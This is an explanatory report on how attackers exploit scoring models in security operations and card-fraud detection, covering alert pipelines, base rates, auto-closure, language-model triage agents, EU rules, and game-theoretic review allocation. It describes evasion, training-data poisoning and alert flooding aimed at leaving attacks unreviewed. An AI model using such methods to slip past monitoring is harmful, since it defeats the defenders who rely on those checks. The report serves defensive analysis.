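# How attackers exploit machine-scored alerts in security operations and fraud detection

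## What do alert scores and fraud scores do?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. A fraud platform checks each payment at a bank or payment company for signs that a thief is spending the account holder's money. Both receive far more events than people can examine, so they rely on a score, a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely an event is to be malicious, fraudulent or worth investigating. The system sends high-scoring events to a person or stops them outright, and lets most low-scoring events pass without human review.

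Attackers can exploit this arrangement by keeping the score of a malicious event low, using up the time of the people who review high scores, or corrupting the records the model learns from. Sometimes they only need a reviewer to trust a wrong score. How much each of these helps them depends on how the scoring works.

### One security alert

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment, and a program on the laptop starts copying saved passwords. The laptop records the program's launch, the files it opens and the connections it makes as raw events, most of which look like thousands of harmless ones. A detection tool compares these events with its rules and models. When something matches, the tool raises an alert, a notice that an event may be malicious. A person or a program must then triage the alert by deciding whether to close it, investigate it now or leave it for later.

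Few alerts reach a person. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, an account of a 2026 conference talk by its data scientist François Labrèche, covers two weeks of data from the many organisations whose systems Sophos monitors.

| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | Computers and networks record logins, file changes, running programs | 11.8 trillion events |
| Detection | Rules and specialised models pick out possible threats | about 2.6 billion alerts |
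| Grouping | Software merges alerts about the same activity | 251.4 million |
| Suppression | Software drops known harmless activity, such as a customer's own security scans | 211 million |
| Severity split | Only high and critical alerts go on to the scoring model | 138,917 |
| Scoring | The model closes alerts with a low probability of being a threat | 81,573 |

That came to fewer than 50 alerts per organisation. The learned score closed about 41% of the alerts that reached it, but the earlier severity split had already set aside all but one alert in 1,500. That split relies on a fixed label that each detector gives its alerts, which Sophos concedes is not always accurate. The set-aside alerts remain available as context. In the case from the talk, two alerts about possible password theft scored high and led analysts to a real infection, while two malware alerts from the same infection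 scored low, probably because alerts of that type are so often wrong. The company tolerates a few such false negatives (malicious events that the system treats as harmless) because an intrusion usually sets off several alerts. This reasoning is sound for intrusions that do set off several alerts, but weaker for an intrusion that sets off only one.

A detector picks suspicious events out of the raw stream, while a triage model closes or ranks existing alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, makes the same distinction between "upstream" detection and "downstream" screening, and notes that the quality of detection limits what screening can achieve.

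Even within triage, scores differ in what they estimate. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the model that orders the queue in Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product. The model ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, by how urgently an analyst should look at them, so a real incident may still rank low if it can do little damage. It cannot rank an attack if no detector raised an alert for it.

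### One card payment

A card payment follows a similar route, but much faster. When a customer presses "pay", the payment company retrieves the recent history of the card or account, computes a score and applies rules that turn the score into an action. Ant International, which runs payment services for digital wallets, shopping platforms and small merchants, allows 250 milliseconds for the whole sequence. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fetching the history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds and running the model takes about 47 on average. This is too fast for a person to take part in the decision, so human investigators review payments afterwards. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) notes that a payment may go through and still lead to a blocked card after an investigator has reviewed it.

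A threshold is the score at which the system's action changes. In an invented example, a payment platform approves payments that score below 0.30, sends those from 0.30 to 0.90 to a reviewer, and blocks those above 0.90. These two thresholds produce the three usual outcomes. A SOC's system likewise closes an alert without human review (auto-closure), puts it in an analyst's queue, or cuts off the suspicious machine or address.

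A fraud team can set its review threshold by comparing the cost of a missed fraud with the cost of a review. If a missed fraud costs 200 euros and a review costs 4, a review pays for itself whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 4/200, or 2%. This calculation assumes that the score is an accurate probability, that reviewers make no mistakes and that there are enough of them, and all three assumptions tend to fail. SOCs often frame the problem differently. Ndichu and colleagues treat it as a constrained optimisation in which the system must close at least a given share of alerts while keeping the share of real attacks among the closed ones, the false-negative rate, as low as possible. They expect the threshold for closing an alert to be very cautious, because a missed intrusion can do far more harm than a wasted quarter of an hour.

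Some platforms instead fix how often they intervene. Ant International ranks its payments by score and acts on a small, constant share of them, because interventions also annoy honest customers. The effective cut-off then depends on the other payments in the traffic.

### How a model learns from past decisions

Most of the models in both settings are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign new cases to a category. Engineers collect past events whose outcomes they know, describe each one by measurable properties called features, and use an algorithm to fit a function from features to outcome. The function then gives each new event a score between 0 and 1.

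Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe such a model for SOC alerts in unusual detail. Their data covers 1,202,868 alerts from six months at Sophos, and analysts placed 161,886 of these in an investigation. The model predicts whether an analyst would place a new alert in an investigation. Much of its input is a running record of what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. The record changes after each new decision, so the scores follow current practice without frequent retraining.

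This score predicts what analysts will do, and only indirectly estimates whether an alert is malicious. An alert that nobody adds to an investigation immediately gets the label "benign". If analysts habitually overlook some kind of intrusion, the alerts it triggers enter the data as evidence that such alerts are harmless.

The function is often a collection of decision trees. A single tree sorts events through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is unusual for this customer and then whether the purchase came from a new device. Each path ends in a group of past payments, and the share of fraud in that group becomes the estimate for any new payment that follows the same path. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds up the results. XGBoost is a popular program for this. Ndichu and colleagues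 explain that boosted trees and their relatives, random forests, are so common for data in rows and columns because they tolerate noisy features, train quickly and are fairly easy to interpret. In the studies their survey covers, neural networks performed little better, except where the data formed a sequence or a network.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, have begun to outperform tree-based models on payment histories, which are sequences. Ant International replaced XGBoost, a tree-based system, with a transformer that takes in up to 300 earlier events. In a randomised live trial, Han and colleagues found that the value of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) as a share of all payments was 37.7% lower than under XGBoost, with the same share of payments subject to intervention. In another part of the trial, the competing models scored payments to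 small merchants for eight weeks without acting on them. The group of payments that the transformer ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of the transactions that turned out to be bad, compared with 7.4% for XGBoost, but about 70% of the bad transactions were still outside that group.

Fraud models also get their training labels late. An analyst can label an alert within hours, but a fraudulent payment looks like any other until the cardholder notices it and complains. Of the fraud reports Ant International had received by late October on payments made in April and May 2026, about 66% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the gap between a decision and its true label the "blind period", during which nobody can directly measure how well the model performs. A new fraud method therefore goes unlabeled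 in the training data for at least that long, though reviewers may notice the pattern sooner.

Some labels never arrive, because a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback and so the company does not find out whether blocking it was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. Performance estimates just lag if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision or the true label, but they become biased if the model's decisions determine which outcomes the company observes. Ant International's eight weeks of scoring without intervening removed that bias but let through payments that the models would have stopped.

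### Why most alerts are false

A good classifier can still produce mostly false alerts, because attacks and fraud are rare. In a hypothetical example, a platform handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones.

- Fraudulent payments flagged: 90% of 1,000, or 900.
- Honest payments flagged: 1% of 999,000, or 9,990.
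- All alerts: 10,890, of which 900, or about 8%, are fraud.

In general, if p is the share of payments that are fraudulent (the base rate), r the share of fraud that the model catches and f the share of honest payments that it flags, then the share of alerts that are fraud is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on f. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Catching more fraud barely helps, because even if a model caught all 1,000 cases, 91% of its alerts would be false. Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection more than two decades ago and called it the "base-rate fallacy". Ndichu and colleagues still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many worthless alerts.

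The invented base rate of 0.1% is plausible. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) runs its tests on a public dataset of European card payments, in which 492 of 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%, are fraud. If the same model scored those transactions, about 13% of its alerts would be fraud.

Suppose the platform's review capacity, the number of alerts its staff can examine in the period, is 2,000, or 18% of the alerts. If staff pick alerts at random, they will review about 165 of the 900 flagged frauds. The other 735 or so will go unreviewed, as will the 100 frauds that the model missed. If the score ranked every fraud above every honest payment, the same 2,000 reviews would cover all 900. Real rankings fall somewhere between, and a fraud's position in the queue can matter as much as whether the model flagged it.

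### Four years of alerts at one SOC

SOCs rarely publish such figures. The best measurement comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 115,617,526 alerts from the network monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The alerts date from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. The centre also provided forensic reports on 227 successful attacks over twenty years, but only 11 of those attacks fall within the period of the alerts. The researchers matched attacks to alerts by network address and date, with guidance from the centre's analysts.

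The researchers examined the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards to find out why they fired. Failed attack attempts, mostly automated scanning, caused 27%. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule fired correctly but the activity had an acceptable explanation. Security firms testing the centre's defences by arrangement caused 2.7 million of these, and about 2.5 million reported only a logging failure. The researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts. Successful attacks caused 1,114, or about 0.01%.

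Of the 1,114 alerts in that tiny share, 1,101 came from one attack in November 2021, when an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password. The other two successful attacks of the period produced 13 alerts between them, fewer than one alert in a million. The database intrusion set off no alert. The alerts began two minutes later, when the intruder used the server to scan other machines. An analyst took almost three and a half hours to recognise the attack and cut the server off, on a day with nearly 18,000 alerts. Yang and colleagues remark that the compromise could have been hard to detect if the intruder had stayed quiet.

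The monitoring tool led the SOC to seven of the 11 attacks. Account holders or other outside parties discovered the other four, including a data theft and a small phishing campaign run from a compromised account. No triage score could have raised those four in the queue of network alerts, because the queue held no alerts related to them.

The Illinois findings may not apply elsewhere. The centre has a SOC of nine people and a deliberately open network that researchers around the world use, so it attracts a lot of scanning that a company firewall would block. The data excludes alerts from software on individual computers. Eleven attacks are too few for a reliable detection rate, and some of the unexplained quarter of the alerts may have come from attacks that nobody noticed. The alerts also came from rules, so the study measures the kind of stream that a score has to sort but does not test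 any score. Still, it shows that a competent SOC can face a base rate far below the one in the payment example, and that much of the noise consists of correct alerts about things that do not matter.

The Illinois figure also looks very different from the one at Sophos, where analysts investigated 13% of the alerts in the training data. Most of the gap is probably due to what each team counted and when. Sophos counted investigations after software had merged and filtered the alerts, while the Illinois team counted alerts from successful break-ins in a much rawer stream. Base rates are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a hit and how much filtering came first.

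### Ways to attack a score

Evasion means changing malicious activity so that a trained model scores it as harmless, without changing the model itself. Successful evasion produces a false negative, so the payment goes through or the alert closes before an analyst sees it.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels a model is trained on. It changes the model itself, so the damage can extend to later events. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters can easily poison a payment model, because even many of them working together would contribute only a tiny share of the transactions used to train it. But they note that systems that retrain often may give recent data extra weight, which makes poisoning easier.

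Alert flooding means generating many alerts so that reviewers have less time for the one that matters. It can succeed even if the model scores every alert correctly, because it targets review capacity. Yang and colleagues found that one reason attacks had gone undiscovered for a long time was that intruders had launched a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a network, to distract the SOC from the real break-in. Most of the long delays date from before 2011, when the centre had fewer staff and poorer logs.

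These classes apply to ranking as well as detection. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that prioritisation can itself become an attack surface. An intruder might evade the model by avoiding the signals that carry the most weight. Someone might also poison it by adding many instances of a normally rare signal to the training data, so that the model learns to treat that signal as common. From the outside, this poisoning looks a lot like flooding.

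How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its internal weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its inner workings and can only submit inputs and observe the results. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses but not how it weighs them. White-box experiments approximate a worst case, and few real fraudsters have that much knowledge.

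Labels such as "black-box" vary somewhat in meaning from study to study. In the work on bank fraud by Carminati and colleagues, which Lunghi and colleagues summarise, even the black-box attacker knows the stolen card's past transactions and has a dataset similar to the bank's, which is much more than the name suggests. But fraudsters have a harder time testing a model than the attacker in a typical laboratory study, who can easily query it many times. To test a payment model, they need stolen cards, which cost money and which the bank may block, and an approved payment does not reveal whether an investigator will stop the card the next day.

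## Where do scores decide without a human reviewer?

Most security products close an alert automatically when they classify the event as harmless, but refer it to a person when they classify it as malicious. This is because cutting off the wrong server can halt a business and draw complaints within minutes, whereas wrongly closing an alert disturbs nobody at the time. Payment systems do decline payments automatically, but a declined customer complains at once, while an approved fraud may go unnoticed for weeks. People therefore check closed alerts and approved payments least, although these are the decisions that help attackers most.

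### Auto-closure at Sophos

The fullest public account of auto-closure is of AACT, the Sophos system whose training data the previous section described. Sophos runs a SOC for paying customers, and AACT receives alerts from the customers' detection tools before Sophos's analysts do.

AACT uses analysts' past decisions on similar alerts to predict whether they would investigate a new one. Alerts count as similar if they are in the same category, usually set by the detector and rule that raised them, or if they involve the same user, machine or other identifiable object at the same customer. The model also considers how unusual the alert is for that customer and a few facts from the alert itself. If the predicted probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches the queue. Otherwise an analyst sees the alert with a score out of ten and the main factors behind it. Scoring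 takes about three seconds, and the analyst's decision is added to the record of past decisions within five minutes.

In tests, the score depended most on how often analysts had investigated the same category of alert at the same customer, so AACT closes alerts largely based on how analysts handled similar ones before. If a customer's backup software sets off the same alert every night and analysts always dismiss it, AACT will soon dismiss it automatically.

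Turcotte and colleagues report that AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months of live use and closed 61% of them. The share depends on which alerts reach the model. In the two weeks of 2026 data described earlier, when only high and critical alerts reached it, the learned score closed 41%.

To measure how often the model was wrong, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that it would have closed. Sophos sampled each alert category separately so that the most common types would not crowd out the rest, and estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36%. The sample also provides new training labels. Sophos does not train the model on alerts that AACT closed, because the model would then learn from its own output.

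A false negative here is an alert that AACT would close but an analyst would have investigated. The 1.36% rate could be the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed, which is the standard definition and the one the researchers use when they test AACT on public data. If about 13% of the live alerts deserved investigation, as in the training data, that would mean about 5,700 wrong closures in six months. The rate could also be the share of closures that were mistakes, which is what a sample of would-be closures most directly measures. That would mean about 26,000 wrong closures. Either total fits the researchers' remark that the rate comes to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, provided that Sophos had more than a thousand customers.

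Few of these mistakes amounted to a missed intrusion. In all but two cases, according to Turcotte and colleagues, the underlying event also set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Both exceptions were discovered later, and the researchers traced them to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. However, nobody examined most of the closed alerts. If AACT closed the only alert for an intrusion, Sophos would learn of it only if that alert was in the sample or someone noticed the damage.

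The audit also cannot reveal mistakes the model learned from the analysts, because an analyst checking the sample will probably make the same ones. The 1.36% measures how well AACT reproduces the judgement of one SOC, as reported by the company that runs both. The researchers give no sample size or margin of error.

Sophos' experts accepted the rate because people make more labelling mistakes as their queue grows. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure the analysts' error rate for comparison. The researchers also consider the risk of evasion low, since an attacker would have to mislead both the analysts and the model.

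The threshold remains a business decision. In a test on 474,034 past alerts that the live system had not already closed, one setting removed 34% of them at a false-negative rate of 1.5%. A higher threshold would have saved more work but missed more alerts that deserved attention.

### Products that resolve alerts themselves

AACT reproduces past decisions. Newer products use a triage agent, a language model that uses tools to gather evidence about an alert and recommends or makes the triage decision. Several large vendors now sell triage agents, and their documentation shows how much each agent may do without a human.

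Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs as soon as a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies the threat as real. As of May 2026, the agent was generally available for emails that employees report as suspicious, while its handling of certain cloud and identity alerts was still in preview.

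The handling of emails that employees report as suspicious is the clearest case of a machine taking over a review queue. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of these emails turn out to be harmless in most organisations, and the agent resolves them automatically, so an analyst sees perhaps one report in ten. If the agent mistakes a phishing email for a harmless one, an employee's correct report may never reach an analyst.

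Microsoft's listed permissions let the agent read security data and manage alerts. Administrators choose which types of alert it handles and can pause it at any time. Each verdict comes with an explanation, and analysts can filter the queue for incidents the agent has worked on. For reported emails, they can also correct a verdict and save the correction as a lesson for similar cases. These controls help an analyst who has reason to look at a closed alert. The documentation describes no routine sample of closed alerts like the one at Sophos, so a customer that wants one has to organise it.

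Automated investigation and response, an older function in the same product family, divides the work in a similar way. It resolves alerts in which it finds no threat. Microsoft's documentation states that removing a threat requires manual approval, but customers can now configure the function to remove groups of malicious messages without approval, as KellyCrider (2025) announced for Microsoft in *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Messages in Automated Investigation and Response (AIR) is GA*.

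The range of alerts that agents handle is growing quickly. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that its Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security product, while security teams "approve critical actions". That figure measures coverage, not how many alerts the agent closes or how many of its verdicts are right.

Google separates the verdict on an alert from the action taken in response. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent by default starts five minutes after an alert so that it can include late-arriving events. It takes about a minute on average. It begins with a quick assessment and stops there if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise it searches logs, consults threat intelligence and reconstructs what ran on the machine, then gives a verdict of true or false positive with a level of confidence. Alerts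 that arrive after a customer has reached its usage limit are not queued, so the agent does not analyse them automatically.

The customer builds a playbook, a set of automated steps that determines what happens after the agent's verdict. The example in Google's *Agentic Automation* closes an alert automatically when the agent is highly confident that it is a false positive, and sends less certain false positives to an analyst. In the same example, a true-positive verdict leads to steps such as isolating a machine or blocking a user. The confidence level therefore acts as a threshold, and each customer decides how far to trust it. There is little public evidence to inform that decision. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google's announcement gave the volume of alerts and the time saved, but no false-positive rates or detailed criteria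 for when containment needs human approval.

CrowdStrike (2025) also lets customers set "when and how automated actions occur". Its agent, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, classifies each new alert from laptops, servers and similar machines, assigns a priority and recommends an action. CrowdStrike reports that the agent agreed with the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time. As with AACT, this is agreement with one vendor's staff, and where most alerts are false, an agent can have a high overall figure and still misjudge many of the few real attacks. The company also claims that the agent saves an average of more than 40 hours of work a week, which it calculated by multiplying the number of alerts by an assumed five minutes each.

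A score can also keep analysts from seeing an alert without closing it. The Microsoft Defender ranking model from the previous section only orders the queue. But Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which large organisations saw up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. In a queue like that, a low enough rank has much the same effect as closure, except that nobody records a decision. Analysts seem to follow the order. Across 473,000 daily queues, they interacted with alert details 5.8% more often under the model's ranking than when the queue was sorted by severity.

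### Alerts that nobody examines

Without automation, many alerts would get no review. According to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), 250 IT and security professionals estimated that their teams leave an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, mostly for lack of time or staff. An average investigation takes 75 minutes, and nearly three-quarters of the organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day. Investigating 50 alerts would take more than 62 hours of work every day. Two in five respondents had disabled a detection rule, or considered doing so, because they could not keep up with the alerts it produced.

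Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for investigating alerts, paid for this survey. In it, 60% of respondents recalled an uninvestigated alert that later became a serious incident. The figure is self-reported and counts organisations where this happened at least once, so it does not measure how dangerous a typical ignored alert is.

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. Fuchs adds that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The estimates of 28% and nearly half probably differ partly because teams count alerts at different stages of filtering and mean different things by "investigate".

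These backlogs strengthen the case for automation. An agent that examines every alert and wrongly closes a few may well miss fewer attacks than a team that never opens a quarter of its queue. It also leaves a verdict on each closed alert that someone can check later. The case is weaker where people used to review the whole queue. It is also weaker where the team takes a closed alert as proof that nothing happened, because an unopened alert would at least still be recognisable as unfinished work.

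### Payments approved by score

Payment systems decide too quickly for an investigator to take part, but they can pause and ask the customer to confirm the purchase, for example in a banking app. EU law calls this strong customer authentication and makes it the normal procedure for electronic payments. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

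A low-risk score can remove this check. Under the exemption for transaction risk analysis, a payment provider may skip authentication for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, if the payment meets three conditions. Real-time analysis must not have found warning signs such as abnormal spending. The amount must not exceed a limit. And the provider's own fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than the reference rate for that limit. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these rates:

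| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, a provider needs a card fraud rate of 0.13% or less to exempt card payments of up to €100, and 0.06% or less for payments of up to €250. This exemption is not available above €500. Providers have an incentive to score accurately, since those that keep fraud low may let customers pay larger amounts without interruption.

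*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the regulation, defines the fraud rate in this test as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. Both authenticated and exempted payments count, and fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money.

A low overall fraud rate does not prove that a score works well on the payments exempted from authentication. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments in a quarter. It authenticates €60 million, of which 0.02%, or €12,000, is fraudulent, and exempts €40 million, of which 0.10%, or €40,000, is fraudulent. The overall rate is €52,000 divided by €100 million, or 0.052%. That is below the 0.06% limit, so the provider may exempt payments of up to €250, even though the rate among its exempted payments is well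 above the limit.

Providers calculate these rates themselves, but the regulation requires an audit at least once a year, by an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that. A provider whose rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption for that type of payment and amount. No similar outside check applies to the error rates that security vendors publish.

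Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on a new payment services directive and regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Until the new rules take effect, the existing exemption and its reference rates continue to apply.

### Comparing exempted and authenticated payments

In a joint report from December 2025, the EBA and the European Central Bank put payment fraud losses across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024. In the August 2024 edition, they found lower fraud rates among payments with strong authentication than without it, especially for cards.

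Comparing fraud among exempted payments with fraud among authenticated ones is a misleading way to judge whether skipping the check is safe, because the score determines which payments are exempted.

Suppose a provider receives a million payments. Its score marks 700,000 as low-risk, and the provider exempts them all from authentication. Of these, 350 (0.05%) are fraudulent. The other 300,000 include 3,000 fraud attempts (1%). Authentication stops 90% of these attempts, so 300 succeed, which is 0.10% of the group. The authenticated payments therefore have twice the fraud rate of the exempted ones, even though authentication prevented 2,700 frauds. Without authentication, the total would rise from 650 frauds to 3,350.

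The groups also differ in other ways. Exempted payments are capped in value, so a few large thefts can raise the fraud rate among authenticated payments but not among exempted ones. Authentication does little against scams in which a criminal persuades the account holder to make the payment, because the real customer passes the check. Many unauthenticated payments never went through risk analysis, and these can raise the rate for unauthenticated payments as a whole. The EBA and the European Central Bank found card fraud rates about ten times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be mandatory. A low overall rate for authenticated payments therefore does not show how well the risk-analysis exemption works.

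A fair test would authenticate a random sample of the payments that the score had marked as low-risk. Comparing the fraud rate in that sample with the rate in the remaining low-risk payments would show how much additional fraud the exemption allows. The test would also inconvenience some customers whom the provider has good reason to trust.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.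 The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions.

Whether the EU's rule on automated decisions covers payment scoring depends mostly on the consequences. A single declined purchase may be too minor, but closing someone's account or refusing to serve them is much more likely to qualify. A decision with a nominal reviewer is still covered, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that one company calculates and another follows almost automatically.

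In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for human review of fraud and security scores. Its strictest duties, including human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. That class includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but the Act expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to listed high-risk systems, so a customer whose payment a fraud model blocks cannot normally rely on it. Most security tools also fall outside the class. Certain safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but the preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

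These rules mainly protect people whom a score flags as suspicious, such as an honest customer whose account a bank has frozen. They do little for the victim of a false negative. When a fraudulent payment passes, payment law protects the account holder by making the provider bear the loss if it did not require strong authentication, unless the customer acted fraudulently. This liability gives banks a financial reason to catch fraudulent payments that their scoring misses.

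A SOC's customers have no equivalent right to a refund. Closing an alert about a server is rarely a decision about an individual, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not normally apply. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, but neither that law nor the AI Act requires a person to review an alert before software closes it. Whether anyone reviews it depends on the settings the customer chooses and its contract with the provider.

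## How does limited review capacity give attackers room?

Most teams that cannot examine every alert start at the top of a ranked queue and stop when the shift ends. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts facing a steady stream of weak alerts skim by severity, write blanket suppression rules and rely on the tool's severity score. These habits leave some alerts unread, and an attacker who can work out which ones can keep their activity among them. This can happen even if every score is accurate, because the attacker only needs the order of review to be predictable.

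### Why a fixed order fails

In an invented example, a SOC receives 10 alerts about databases and 10 about laptops each shift, and can review 10 of the 20. One of the alerts comes from an attacker, who chose whether to target a database or a laptop. If the attack goes undetected, the organisation loses 100 on a database or 40 on a laptop, and the attacker gains the same amount. A reviewed attack always fails.

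A SOC that follows the score's order reviews all ten database alerts and no laptop alerts. This order seems right, since missing a database alert does two and a half times as much damage as missing a laptop alert, but an attacker who knows the order will target a laptop and gain 40 every time.

The SOC can do better by splitting its reviews between the two types of alert and picking alerts at random within each type. If it reviews a share x of the database alerts, it has capacity left for a share 1 − x of the laptop alerts. The attacker then gains, on average, 100 × (1 − x) from attacking a database and 40 × x from attacking a laptop. The attacker will choose the target with the larger average gain, so the SOC does best when the two gains are equal, at x = 5/7.

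| What the SOC reviews | Gain from a database attack | Gain from a laptop attack | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All database alerts | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of each type | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 5/7 of database alerts, 2/7 of laptop alerts | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| All laptop alerts | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the reviews evenly is worse than the fixed order, so randomness helps only if the proportions roughly suit the losses. For example, reviewing seven database alerts and three laptop alerts, picked at random, limits the attacker to 30.

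A fixed review order fails because the scores behind it are learned from past alerts, and attackers can change targets after the SOC has set the order. If they move to laptops, and laptop alerts rank too low to be reviewed, the old estimate for those alerts becomes wrong without the SOC noticing.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other observes it and picks the best reply. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a critical review of the field, describes it as a common way to model a defender whose configuration an attacker can study. The SOC in the example could publish its proportions, as long as the attacker cannot tell which individual alerts it will review. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes this point for a defender who randomly chooses which network connections to monitor. If the attacker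 sees which connections were chosen before acting, randomising is no better than the best fixed choice.

### What alert flooding buys

Suppose the attacker in the example also triggers ten harmless laptop alerts, so the SOC now has 20 of them. It still reviews 10 alerts in total, which is now a smaller share of the queue. Its best split is to review two-thirds of the database alerts and one-sixth of the laptop alerts, which lets the attacker gain 33.3 on average instead of 28.6. If the SOC does not notice the flood and keeps its old split, the gain is 34.3.

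When it pays to review both types, the attacker's best gain is

(N₁ + N₂ − B) / (N₁/L₁ + N₂/L₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of alerts of each type, L₁ and L₂ the losses from an undetected attack, and B the number of reviews. The formula also gives the price of undoing a flood. To push the gain back down to 28.6, the SOC would need almost 13 reviews per shift instead of 10.

However many laptop alerts the attacker adds, the gain stays below 40, which is what the attacker could gain if nobody reviewed laptop alerts. Adding ten harmless database alerts would do more damage. The SOC would have to use all its reviews on databases and would still cover only half of those alerts, so the attacker could expect to gain 50. Flooding therefore helps the attacker most when it targets the alerts that are most harmful for the SOC to skip, although attackers may find those harder to trigger.

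Alerts take long enough to review that even a modest flood can tie up analysts. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At that rate, 100 extra alerts would take 17 to 33 hours of work. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious failures more to sudden surges in alerts than to the usual background rate. A SOC with enough staff for an average day may have no spare capacity during a surge, and an attacker only has to keep the flood going until the real attack is finished.

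Flooding can also do harm after the surge has passed. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) examines systems that collect warnings about new threats from social media and forums, where anyone can post false ones. Fake warnings take up analysts' time even when analysts recognise them, and any that analysts accept may enter the training data and poison it. Repeated false alerts also make analysts trust the model less, even when it is right.

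### The first review games

With two types of alert, a few lines of algebra give the best split of review capacity. Real queues have many types whose volumes change constantly, and attackers can combine several attacks, so researchers have built larger games and solved them by computer.

In 2017, Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues presented the first such game for alerts in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*. Their method, which later studies call GAIN, ranks alert types and reviews every alert of one type before starting on the next. It sets the ranking before anyone knows how many alerts will arrive, so a day with many alerts of a high-ranking type can use up the whole review budget.

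Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, fixed part of this problem by capping the effort spent on each alert type and randomizing the order in which types are reviewed. Their method, RIO, was meant for cases such as hospital employees looking up the records of relatives or neighbours. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could check.

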